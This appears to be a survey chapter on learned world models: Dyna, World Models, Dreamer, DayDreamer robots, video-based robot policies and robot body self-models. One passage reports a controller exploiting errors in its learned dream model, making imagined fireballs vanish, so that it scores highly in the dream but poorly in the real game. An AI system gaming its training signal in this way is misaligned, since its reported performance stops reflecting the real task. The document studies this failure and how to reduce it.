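Generating video for each candidate plan is still slow, and Zhang, Huang and Du suggest faster ways to sample it. Other recent systems generate video and actions together in a single policy. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy on the model's predictions and starting the search from the actions that policy proposes.

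## Training a policy on imagined experience

A planner such as MuZero runs its forward model every time it chooses an action. An agent can also run the model in advance to generate experience and train a policy on it. Researchers often call this experience "imagined", or a dream.

Richard Sutton set out the idea in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. After each real step, a Dyna agent adjusts its policy from the reward, as a model-free agent would, and updates its model of what actions lead to. It then runs the model on situations it has met before and uses the same rule to adjust its policy from the predicted outcomes.

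Suppose a delivery robot drives from A to B to C and then to a loading dock, where it earns a reward of 1. The robot sets the value of each position to the reward for the next move plus 0.9 times the value of the next position, and all values start at zero. On the first trip only C gains a value, 1, because the positions after A and B were still worth nothing when the robot left them. A second trip gives B a value of 0.9, and a third gives A 0.81. After the first trip, a robot with a model can instead rehearse the moves from B and then from A, and reach the same values without driving the route again. Sutton designed Dyna to do no planning between perceiving a situation and acting on it.

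### Learning inside a dream

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied this approach to video games in *World Models*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls their paper the first to make dreaming in a latent space work at scale on pixels, and traces the design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber.

Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a latent vector. A recurrent memory network takes that vector and the action and predicts a probability distribution over the next vector. A small controller chooses actions from the latent vector and the memory network's internal state. In one game the controller had 1,088 parameters, compared with about six million in the other two networks. Because it was so small, the researchers could train it with an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many variants and builds on the best.

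In that game, based on *Doom*, the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the vision and memory networks on them. The memory network also learned to predict whether the player was about to die. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved the controller using only the memory network's predictions in place of the game.

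In early experiments, the controller learned to exploit errors in the world model. It moved in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing, and when a fireball began to form, it could move so that the fireball vanished. Neither strategy works in the real game. Planners can exploit model errors in the same way, but here training builds the mistake into the policy. The controller also had an unfair advantage in the imagined game because it could read the memory network's hidden state, which is like reading a game's internal memory instead of only looking at the screen.

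The remedy was to make the dream noisier by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next latent vector from the predicted distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
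| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Controllers trained in the two least noisy dreams did no better than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the dream never fired whatever the controller did, so it could get a nearly perfect score there without learning to dodge. Adding noise makes the monsters fire again and makes the model's responses less repeatable, so tricks that depend on one exact response stop working. With too much noise, the dream becomes too hard to learn from.

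The temperature with the highest dream score had the lowest score in the real game, so dream scores did not show which temperature was best. Finding a good one required tests in the real game, even though the controller never trained there. Scores at the best temperature varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556.

### Dreamer's training cycle

Random play was enough to learn the fireball game, but in a harder environment an agent can reach many situations only after it has gained some skill. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore suggested alternating between collecting data and training. The Dreamer agents do this throughout training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

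The agent first acts in the real environment using its policy network, the actor, and stores what happens. It then fits its recurrent state-space model to stored sequences. The model learns to predict the next latent state, the reward, and whether the episode will continue.

The agent then runs rollouts, starting from latent states that the model has computed from stored observations. The actor chooses an action, the model's prior predicts the next latent state, and the process repeats for up to 16 steps. The model does not need to produce images, so a computer can run thousands of rollouts at once.

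Many tasks take far longer than 16 steps, so a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each latent state, as one of MuZero's networks does. Its training target for a state combines the predicted reward with what should follow:

target = reward + γ × [(1 − λ) × critic's estimate for the next state + λ × target for the next state].

The discount γ (0.997 in DreamerV3) makes later rewards count slightly less. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the target gives to the rest of the rollout instead of the critic's estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, the target is the critic's estimate.

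Suppose a two-step rollout has rewards of 0 and then 1, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The critic estimates 2 for the middle state and 4 for the last. The target for the middle state is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the target for the first state is 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.6) = 2.97. If the critic's estimate for the first state was 2.5, the rollout went better than expected, so training makes the actor more likely to choose the same action there. The actor also receives a small bonus for varying its actions, which helps it explore.

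Short rollouts limit how far the model's errors can compound, but they make the agent depend heavily on the critic. With a constant reward and a discount of 0.997, the first 16 steps account for only about 5% of a state's value.

The improved actor then returns to the real environment and collects more data. If it has learned to exploit a mistake in the model, the real outcome will differ from the prediction, and the next round of fitting can correct the mistake. The model in the fireball game was never corrected this way, because its training data didn't include the situations the controller tried to bring about.

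In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. It did better than PPO in every group of tasks, and better than MuZero on the Atari games with a fraction of MuZero's computing resources. When the researchers stopped different training signals from shaping the latent state, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the observations and less on predicting rewards and values. This result suggests that a model can support good control without being fitted to the reward, which is the opposite of MuZero's approach.

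The best-known result was in the video game *Minecraft*, where the task was to obtain 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to do this without human recordings or a series of easier lessons. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond at least once within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, though not necessarily in every game. The researchers simplified the controls by providing single commands for crafting items and removing the need to hold down a key to break blocks.

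### Learning from recordings only

A robot that explores with a half-trained policy can damage itself or its surroundings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to play *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game itself. It had to use ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

A large transformer network first learned to predict the next latent frame from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict the reward for each. Finally, the researchers improved the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, updating only small policy and value networks attached to the unchanged transformer. A penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation, and therefore close to behavior covered by the recordings.

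The recordings raised a version of the problem that Jordan and Jacobs had when balancing a pole. In the clips chosen for each task, players usually succeed. If the task was to collect wood, a model given the task as input could learn to predict wood whatever the player did, and a policy trained on its predictions would receive imaginary rewards for useless actions. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues kept task information out of the frame predictions, so these depended directly only on the frames and actions. They also trained those predictions on a general sample of the recordings instead of the successful clips.

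In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never obtained a diamond. Dreamer 4's own policy was also slower and less successful before the imagined training. This comparison is better evidence for the value of that training because the underlying network was the same. The researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of prompts leading to the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the order of the subtasks.

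In another test, a person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Most of the training video did not need action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85% of the improvement in pixel accuracy that full labelling would give. A world model can therefore learn most of what it needs from ordinary video, and a small amount of labelled data turns it into a forward model. Dreamer 4's larger network is slower to sample from than its predecessors, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later updates.

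### A drone and four robots

Imagined experience is most valuable for physical robots, which cannot practise faster than real time. In *Learning to Fly via Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a drone they had built, using 30 minutes of flight data. A conventional controller flew for about the first ten minutes, and the learned policy flew the rest.

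The model generated rollouts of three to ten steps, each covering 72 milliseconds. To improve the policy, the researchers worked backwards through the model to find how changes in the commands would change the predicted reward. Jordan and Rumelhart used a forward model in much the same way, but started from the error in a real outcome. Here the model also predicted the outcome, so an error in the model could skew the policy's training until the next real flight.

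The drone had to fly to a marker and hover within 30 cm of it for three seconds. The researchers compared three sets of sensors over nine combinations of start and goal, with the drone's heading fixed.

| Information about the drone's motion | Success rate | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity from tracking cameras | 100% | 2.5 s |
| Position from tracking cameras | 100% | 7.6 s |
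| Onboard range and motion sensors | 44% | 17.2 s |

Without a velocity reading, the model had to infer velocity from changes in position, and the drone swung back and forth over the marker before settling. When the model also had to control heading, its success rate with position alone fell to 67%. All the learned computation ran on a small onboard computer, but even the version with onboard sensors got its compass heading and the marker's position from the external cameras. A conventional controller kept the drone level.

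Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained four robots with the second version of Dreamer, using no simulator and the same settings throughout.

| Robot | Task | Learning time | Model-free comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged A1 | Roll off its back, stand up and walk | 1 hour | Learned only to roll over |
| UR5 arm | Move balls between two bins | 8 hours | Dropped balls back in the same bin |
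| XArm, a cheaper arm | Move a soft object between two bins | 10 hours | Dropped the object back in the same bin |
| Wheeled Sphero | Drive to a fixed place using a camera image | 2 hours | Did about equally well |

After the A1 had learned to walk, the researchers repeatedly knocked it over with a large pole. Within ten minutes of further learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly roll back onto its feet after hard ones. Because the robot kept learning during the pushes, this is evidence that it could adapt quickly, not that its original policy was robust. The result comes from a single training run. The XArm, which had trained at night, adapted more slowly to a change in light. Its performance dropped when sunlight reached the scene at sunrise and took about five hours to recover.

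*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses DayDreamer as its main example of this kind of learning on real robots. *Dream to Fly* (2025) studies model-based reinforcement learning for drones that fly by vision. Dreamer 4's world model was also trained on robot recordings, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but this tested the model, not a policy on a real robot. Hou and colleagues describe a recent shift towards using learned world models as simulators for further training existing robot policies, including vision-language-action models.

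### Which parts run while the agent acts

A system can depend on a forward model for its training and make little or no use of it afterwards. For example, a Dyna agent would go on choosing the same actions if someone deleted its model after training. This matters for AE-2, the embodiment indicator in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), which lists properties for assessing whether AI systems might be conscious. AE-2 requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use the model "in perception or control".

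| System | Parts needed only for training | Parts that run while it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Model and its predicted outcomes | Policy |
| Fireball game | Dream rollouts and prediction of death | Vision network, memory network's state and controller |
| DreamerV3 and DayDreamer | Rollouts, reward prediction, critic and image reconstruction | State filter and actor |
| Drone | Rollouts, reward prediction and value estimates | State filter and policy |

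Once training ends, Dreamer still needs the filter that estimates the present state, but not the long rollouts. The actor chooses each action from that estimate "without lookahead planning". The prior is also unnecessary when an image is available. The drone's filter uses prediction more directly. Like a Kalman filter, it weighs a prediction based on the last command against an estimate from the sensors.

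A second experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, on a car-racing game, suggests how much the memory network can contribute. The controller, trained in the real game, scored 632 when it received only the current frame's latent vector and 906 when it also received the memory network's state. A score of 900 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that the network's state already contains information about what is coming, so the controller does not have to run rollouts. But the state also contains information about the past, such as how fast the car has been moving, so better state estimation could explain part of the improvement. A more complex controller scored 788 without the memory network, so some of the gap was also due to the original controller's simplicity.

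Training and action are harder to separate in a robot that keeps learning while it acts. In DayDreamer, one process computed the robots' actions while another ran rollouts and updated the policy. The A1 robot responded to each push with its current policy, without using the rollouts directly, but training on them changed the policy it used for pushes a few minutes later.

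## Robot policies built on video prediction

Dreamer 4 learned mostly from video without action labels, and robotics has moved in the same direction. Ordinary video is plentiful, but recordings that include a robot's commands are scarce because someone usually has to steer the robot by hand to make them. In 2025 and 2026, many roboticists therefore began to build policies on pretrained video generators, whose training videos show how cloth folds and cups fall. A world action model is a robot policy built on a video or world model and trained to both predict the future and produce actions.

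The main alternative, a vision-language-action model, usually starts from a network trained on still images and text. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pretraining helps a robot more with understanding instructions than with making unfamiliar movements. Such a robot may move a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it can recognise her and has practised the movement, but it will fail to untie a shoelace if its robot data never included that skill. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a vision-language-action model must learn about scenes, physics and motor control from the same pairs of observations and actions. A video model can learn much of the physics without action labels.

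Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA gave a system called DreamZero video without recorded actions, either 20 minutes of a different robot or 12 minutes of people. They report that its performance on unfamiliar tasks rose by more than 42% relative to its earlier level.

### How a video model generates a future

A video generator starts from random noise and turns it into a video over a series of steps. Most of the systems below use a method called flow matching. In training, the procedure mixes a real video y with random noise ε,

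x = (1 − t)y + tε,

where t lies between 0 and 1. The network sees x and t and learns to predict ε − y, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a new video, it starts with pure noise at t = 1 and moves a little way in the opposite direction at each step until t = 0.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (y = −1) or on the right (y = +1), and the training videos show both equally often. At t = 1, the noise contains no information about the side, so the network's best guess is the average, 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. If the noise is 0.6 and the model takes four equal steps, its best guesses are 0, 0.20, 0.62 and 1.00, and the robot passes on the right. Starting from −0.6 would have led to the left. The initial noise determines which future the model generates, but the guesses take several steps to converge on it. Each step runs a network with billions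 of parameters, which makes video generation slow.

### Four ways to connect video and action

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four designs. The most direct is to generate a future and then recover the action that would produce it:

ô ~ p(· | o, l)

a ~ q(· | o, ô).

Here o is the current observation, l the instruction, ô the predicted frames and a the actions. The second network, q, is an inverse model. Engineers can train the first network on ordinary video and the second on robot recordings. The weakness is that the actions depend on the quality of the predicted video. If it shows a cup jumping into the gripper, no action will make that happen.

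Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC and the robot-factored models, the video network in this design makes a forecast that does not depend on any action the robot is considering. It is therefore a world model but not a forward model.

Li and colleagues' system, LingBot-VA, predicts the next frames from past frames and past actions, then uses an inverse model to find the next actions. The past actions help it track the arm's position, but the next action is not an input to the forecast, so LingBot-VA cannot compare two possible next actions by predicting the result of each. Zhang and colleagues class it as a joint model because one network handles both video and actions, although it generates the video first.

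A second design runs the video model only partway and passes its internal features to an action network. This is faster than generating a full video, but it leaves no finished video for a person to check. Zhang and colleagues warn that the action network may be relying on features that correlate with the task rather than on information about the future. These features, too, depend on the observation and instruction, not on a proposed action.

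Joint models generate video and actions together, which Zhang and colleagues write as

(ô, a) ~ p(· | o, l).

DreamZero removes noise from the frames and actions at the same time, so each can influence the other, and the resulting video usually matches what the robot then does. But the model generates the actions as well as the video, rather than only predicting what a given action will do. In principle, the joint distribution also contains a forward model, since one could fix the action and generate the matching video. However, a network trained only on sensible actions may predict badly when given a poor one, for the same reason that Jordan and Jacobs could not rely on their network to separate the push from the state.

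*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a joint model that is a forward model in the strict sense when it receives an action as input. Half of each training batch trains it to produce actions along with the resulting state and its value. A quarter trains it to predict the next state and value from a given action, and the last quarter trains it to predict the value alone.

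The remaining design uses video prediction only as an extra training task. The policy shares a network with a video predictor, in the hope that learning to predict will improve the features both use, and engineers remove the predictor before the robot acts. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is one such system. Its video and action branches both receive the current frame, but neither receives the other's output, so the forecast does not depend on the robot's action even during training. The design poorly fits Zhang and colleagues' definition of a world action model as one that couples action with prediction while it runs, because it no longer predicts the future at that point.

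### Results for three systems

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of 6,000 trials. The best vision-language-action model in the comparison scored 97.4%, so there was little room to improve. RoboCasa, a harder set of kitchen tasks, gives better evidence that the video model reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Cosmos Policy scored 67.1% there after training on 50 demonstrations per task, while the next best systems scored 66.4% with 300.

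The researchers also tested the policy on a real two-armed robot, where it completed an average of 93.6% of each task over 101 trials. To check whether the pretrained video model mattered, they trained the same network from random weights. This version scored 80.8 at folding a shirt, 18.7 points lower than the pretrained one, and moved so jerkily that they stopped testing it for fear of damaging the robot.

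Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes and shops, then tested it in new places with new objects. On ten kinds of task from the training data, it averaged 62.2% progress, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks not in the data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The competing models had first trained on thousands of hours of other robot data, then on the same recordings as DreamZero.

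These scores give credit for partly completed tasks, so they are higher than success rates would be. On a different robot arm, DreamZero scored 49% for progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). The two vision-language-action models completed five and three attempts. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then followed closely.

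Yuan and colleagues report that LingBot-VA had a success rate of 92.9% in uncluttered scenes on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 82.7% for the vision-language-action model π0.5. Both models had first been trained on other robot data. Without that training, LingBot-VA scored 80.6%, so starting from a video model was not enough by itself to put it ahead of π0.5.

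The results for Cosmos Policy and DreamZero come only from their developers. Other groups have had mixed results with their own video-based policies. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) describes a policy that generates a video and then recovers the action from it. The policy succeeded in 96.7% of trials on three simulated tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 65% for π0.5. But when Yuan and colleagues had a real robot fold towels, π0.5 with its earlier robot training succeeded more often and finished faster than any of their video-based policies.

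### Learning from video or imagining the future

A video-based policy might do well because it predicts the future before acting, or because learning to predict video gave it better features. Yuan and colleagues separated these explanations by training four versions of one system. One predicted video during training but not while acting. Two others predicted the future while acting, one together with the actions and the other before them. The fourth was not trained to predict video on the robot data, though it still started from the pretrained video model.

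| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video prediction in training only | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video generated first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction on robot data | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Imagining the future made almost no difference on average, while removing video prediction from training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and about 4 on LIBERO. Results were similar in the towel-folding test, where the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the other three.

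The averages hide large differences between tasks. Generating the video first raised success at moving a stapler onto a pad from 70.5% to 87%, but lowered success at pressing a stapler from 93.5% to 53.5%. More importantly, the robots in these simulations were performing tasks they were trained on.

To test unfamiliar conditions, Kapoor and colleagues retrained the Fast-WAM design on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes, and compared it with a policy that generated the video first. Both policies used the same pretrained video model and action networks of the same size. Each figure below is an average over three tasks in surroundings that were not in the training data, with 20 trials per task on the real robot.

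| Test | No future while acting | Video generated first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The policy that did not predict the future often handled the wrong object, or abandoned the right one after missing it. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never placed all three.

On LIBERO itself, the same two designs scored 96.9% and 97.9%, consistent with the small difference Yuan and colleagues found there. When Kapoor and colleagues changed the objects, positions, wording or task, the averages fell to 44.5% and 51.6%. On unfamiliar tasks, the video model can still predict a reasonable future, and recovering a movement from a video is probably a similar problem whatever the task. An action network that uses only the current image has to determine the right movement itself.

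A gap of 67 to 87 points is too large to dismiss as chance, but part of it may come from guidance, a technique that video generators commonly use. Guidance runs the network with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, so that the video follows the instruction more closely. Kapoor and colleagues say that guidance is important in unfamiliar surroundings, and the policy without a generated future was particularly bad at following instructions. They also compared a retrained version of someone else's design with an approach close to their own, so a replication by another group would be useful.

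Their own system, iWAM, suggests that a robot needs to choose one future but does not need a finished video of it. iWAM trains the video network to jump from noise to a future in one step, and gives the action network the features from that jump. In the obstacle example, the video network would learn to go straight from 0.6 to 1 instead of guessing 0.

During training, the noise also has to match the demonstration. If the demonstrator passed on the left but the noise produces a future of passing on the right, the action network learns to steer left from features for passing on the right. iWAM avoids this by running the process backwards from the demonstrated future to find the matching noise. In the DROID simulations, iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of trials, while a simpler version that used random noise and an ordinary video model without the one-step jump succeeded in under 3%. In real trials,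 a faster variant of iWAM succeeded in 51 of 60 (85%) and the policy that generated a full video succeeded in 48, a difference too small to show that either is better.

Unlike these comparisons, Cosmos Policy tests a forward model, because its predictions take a proposed action as input. Its planner proposes several sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. At first its predictions were too optimistic. The demonstrations on the real robot showed only successes, and the model could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of a bag's slider. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of the model on 648 recorded attempts, including failures.

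The robot's average score on two difficult tasks rose by 12.5 points when it used this copy as its forward model. The extra data is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a variant that used data from the same attempts but scored actions directly, without predicting their results, did worse.

### Reducing the delay

The planner takes about five seconds to choose two seconds of movement, which is too slow if anything else in the scene is moving. Even without planning, DreamZero originally needed about 5.7 seconds to produce one sequence of actions on a single processor. Ye and colleagues cut this to about 150 milliseconds. The times below are calculated from the cumulative speed-ups they report on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware.

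| Change | Time per action sequence |
|---|---|
| Original method | 5.2 s |
| Run both parts of guidance at once on two processors | 3.2 s |
| Reuse earlier results when successive steps are similar | 1.1 s |
| Compile the program for the hardware | 0.52 s |
| Use faster basic operations and scheduling | 0.39 s |
| Store numbers less precisely | 0.34 s |
| Generate the actions in one step | 0.15 s |

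Reducing the number of denoising steps normally makes the actions worse, because they depend on a video that is still mostly noise. Ye and colleagues dealt with this by training DreamZero to produce clean actions from noisy video. LingBot-VA uses a similar method and stops before its video is finished, so neither system needs a complete video of the future before the robot moves.

Both systems also compute the next actions while the robot carries out the current ones. Each DreamZero sequence has 48 actions and lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot can keep moving while it waits for a new one. The system can replace the sequence about seven times a second. DreamZero then replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real camera images. This stops errors in the video from building up, much as replanning did for the cart.

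A simpler way to save time is to leave out the video. On an ordinary graphics card, Yuan and colleagues' policy took 190 milliseconds without generating video of the future and 810 milliseconds when it generated the video first. iWAM was slightly slower than a design that generated no video, but about six times faster than one that generated it first. Based on these results, a robot that repeats familiar tasks can probably do without the video, while a robot in a new place has good reason to spend some of that time generating it.

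## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

The video models behind recent robot policies predict frames that contain both the robot's arm and the cup it is reaching for. These models represent the arm as one more moving object, even if it follows the robot's commands more closely than anything else in view. A body self-model represents the body separately. One test for a self-model is to change the surroundings and then the body. The model should stay as accurate as before when the room is rearranged, but bending the robot's forearm should make it wrong in every room. The cart's gain fails this test because it mixes the effects of the wheels and the floor.

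### Body schema and body image

Research on how people represent their bodies uses two main terms. In *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, Hoffmann (2022) uses "body schema" for sensory and motor capacities that work without awareness, and "body image" for a person's perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about their own body. Scratching an ear lobe in the dark relies on the body schema, while the belief that one's ears are too big is part of the body image. In an earlier survey, *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, Hoffmann (2020) warns that both terms cover a range of observations and do not name known mechanisms in the brain.

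Engineers use a robot's body model to plan and control movement, which is the function of the body schema. But the traditional model is closer in form to the body image, because it explicitly lists the true length of each link and the direction of each joint. Hoffmann calls this "body image taken to the extreme". He compares robots to Ian Waterman, a man who lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck and learned to control his movements by watching them. Neural networks that learn a body model fall between the body schema and the body image. They have no weight that represents the length of the forearm and nothing like a person's attitudes to their own body, but some can produce a picture of the whole body.

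### Inferring a body from its tilt

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported that a four-legged robot had inferred its own structure from how its body tilted. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The researchers supplied a physics simulator and a set of limbs, but not the arrangement of the limbs. The robot moved its joints and recorded the tilt, and a program searched for simulated bodies that tilted the same way when they made the same movements.

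The program kept 15 candidate models of the robot's body and had the robot perform the movement on which their predictions disagreed most. For example, if half the candidates had a limb attached to the trunk and half had it attached to another limb, a movement that tilted the two kinds differently would eliminate some of them. A planner that penalized disagreement would have avoided these movements. After 16 movements, the program used the best candidate to design a way of walking.

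This method found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. The advantage was clearer after the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The program now only had to adjust the sizes of the limbs, and its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions. The robot then moved forward again with a new gait. For walking, the researchers chose the run whose candidate models agreed most, so the result shows the method at its best. Hoffmann also points out that the simulator was an engineered model of the body and its environment. The robot therefore had to infer how its limbs fitted together without having to learn any physics.

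### From the gripper to the whole arm

Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced the simulator with a neural network in 2019. According to Columbia University's announcement of the work, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), an arm with four joints moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. The robot succeeded every time at picking up objects and dropping them into a container when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the model alone. After the researchers fitted a deformed part, the robot detected the change, retrained the model and did the task almost as well as before.

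Evarts writes that the robot did not initially know whether it was a spider, a snake or an arm. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* that earlier self-models predicted only quantities chosen in advance, such as the gripper's position. Such a model can omit the links that carry the gripper, so in a crowded space a planner using it could bring the gripper to its target but drive the elbow into a shelf.

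The researchers' network takes a set of joint angles and a point in space, and estimates how far that point would be from the arm's surface. A planner can check many points on an obstacle and reject any posture in which the arm would touch one. To train the network, they surrounded a real arm with five depth cameras and recorded its shape in 7,888 random poses. Strictly, the network predicts the arm's shape from its posture rather than its next state from an action, but it works as a forward model when the command specifies the joint angles and the motors reach them.

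In simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the arm 100 tasks in which it had to touch a ball without hitting a large block. The planner produced 95 paths that it predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were. Learning the whole shape also made it easier to predict the gripper's position. A network that reused part of the self-model was off by about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for one trained from scratch.

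The researchers then unplugged one of the real arm's motors so that its joint stayed at 90 degrees, and in a separate test they attached a plastic stick to the gripper. In both cases, the shape that the cameras recorded no longer matched the prediction. To find the cause, the program searched for the joint angles at which the old model best fitted the new shape. With the motor unplugged, the best fit had that joint at about 90 degrees whatever the command. With the stick attached, the best-fitting angles agreed with the commands, so the motors were working and the arm's shape must have changed. About 50 new observations and eight minutes of training were enough to update the model. However, the program was choosing between two explanations that the researchers had supplied, and they left combinations of the two for later work.

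Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a network to model a robot arm using one ordinary camera in a fixed position. A single view does not show depth, but when the base of the arm turns, the camera records the arm from a new side. The network predicts the arm's outline in the camera image from the joint angles, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and real outlines. After training the network on about 10,000 images, the researchers used it to make a real arm trace a spiral and move around obstacles whose positions they supplied. When they replaced a link with a bent one, further training made the predicted outlines match the real ones again. They measured the model's accuracy only on flat images, so the size of its errors in three dimensions is unknown.

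Hu and colleagues built the equations for rotation about the first two joints into the network, although they present this as learning without prior knowledge of how the joints move the arm. They also painted the arm black and blue and placed it in front of a plain background. A color filter could then pick out the arm, so the robot did not have to discover which part of the image was its body.

### How each point moves with each motor

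A soft robot hand has no rigid links to measure, and its material weakens with use. Li, Zhang and colleagues learned self-models for such robots from video in the MIT study *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (2024), later published in *Nature*. Their method relies on the Jacobian, a set of numbers describing how far a point moves when each command changes slightly.

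A two-joint arm on a flat page shows how this works. The upper arm is 30 cm long and points right from the shoulder. The forearm is 20 cm long and points straight up the page from the elbow. If positive turns are counterclockwise and angles are in radians, then for small turns the hand moves as follows, in centimetres:

movement to the right = −20 × shoulder turn − 20 × elbow turn

movement up = 30 × shoulder turn + 0 × elbow turn.

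The numbers −20, −20, 30 and 0 are the hand's Jacobian in this posture. To move the hand 3 cm up, a controller can solve the two equations and turn the shoulder by 0.1 radians and the elbow by −0.1 radians, about 6 degrees each. The hand ends up only about 1.5 mm to the left of its target. For turns ten times as large, the same equations predict a movement of 30 cm straight up, but the hand moves 25 cm up and 14 cm to the left. The controller therefore has to make small movements and find a new Jacobian after each one.

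Every point has its own Jacobian. The following table gives the effect of turning each joint by 0.1 radians.

| Point | Shoulder turn | Elbow turn |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 3 cm up | No movement |
| Middle of the forearm | 1 cm left, 3 cm up | 1 cm left |
| Hand | 2 cm left, 3 cm up | 2 cm left |
| A cup on the table | No movement | No movement |

Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate such a table for every point in view. They write the prediction as

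δx = J(x, I) δu,

where x is the point, I the camera image, δu the change in the commands and δx the resulting movement. The image takes the place of joint sensors, because it shows the robot's current posture. This is a forward model for small movements. To use it for control, a program searches for the command change whose predicted movement is closest to the desired one.

For training, 12 cameras recorded a robot making random movements for two to three hours. The network predicted how the scene would move in one camera's view, given an image from another camera and the change in the robot's commands. It learned from its prediction errors, without anyone labelling which motor moved which part. After training, one camera was enough to control the robot.

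With this method, a commercial robot hand with 16 joints opened and closed its fingers with errors of under 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. A $270 arm with a lot of play in its joints followed paths in the air to within 6 mm on average. The researchers also glued a rod carrying 350 g of weights to a soft, wrist-like platform, which made the platform lean. The platform still came within about 7 mm of its target, with no further training. This result supports the value of frequent correction more than the accuracy of the self-model, which had learned from a platform without the weight.

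The method fails when the camera cannot show what a command will do. For example, an outside view may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, which determines how the body will move when the leg pushes. The researchers also let each robot settle before recording it, so the model describes where points end up, not the motion in between.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

A robot can recover from damage without updating a model of its body. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully and colleagues had damaged robots search for a behavior that still worked. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) explains that the search relies on a map made before the damage. To make the map, a program simulates the intact robot and records how well thousands of different behaviors should perform.

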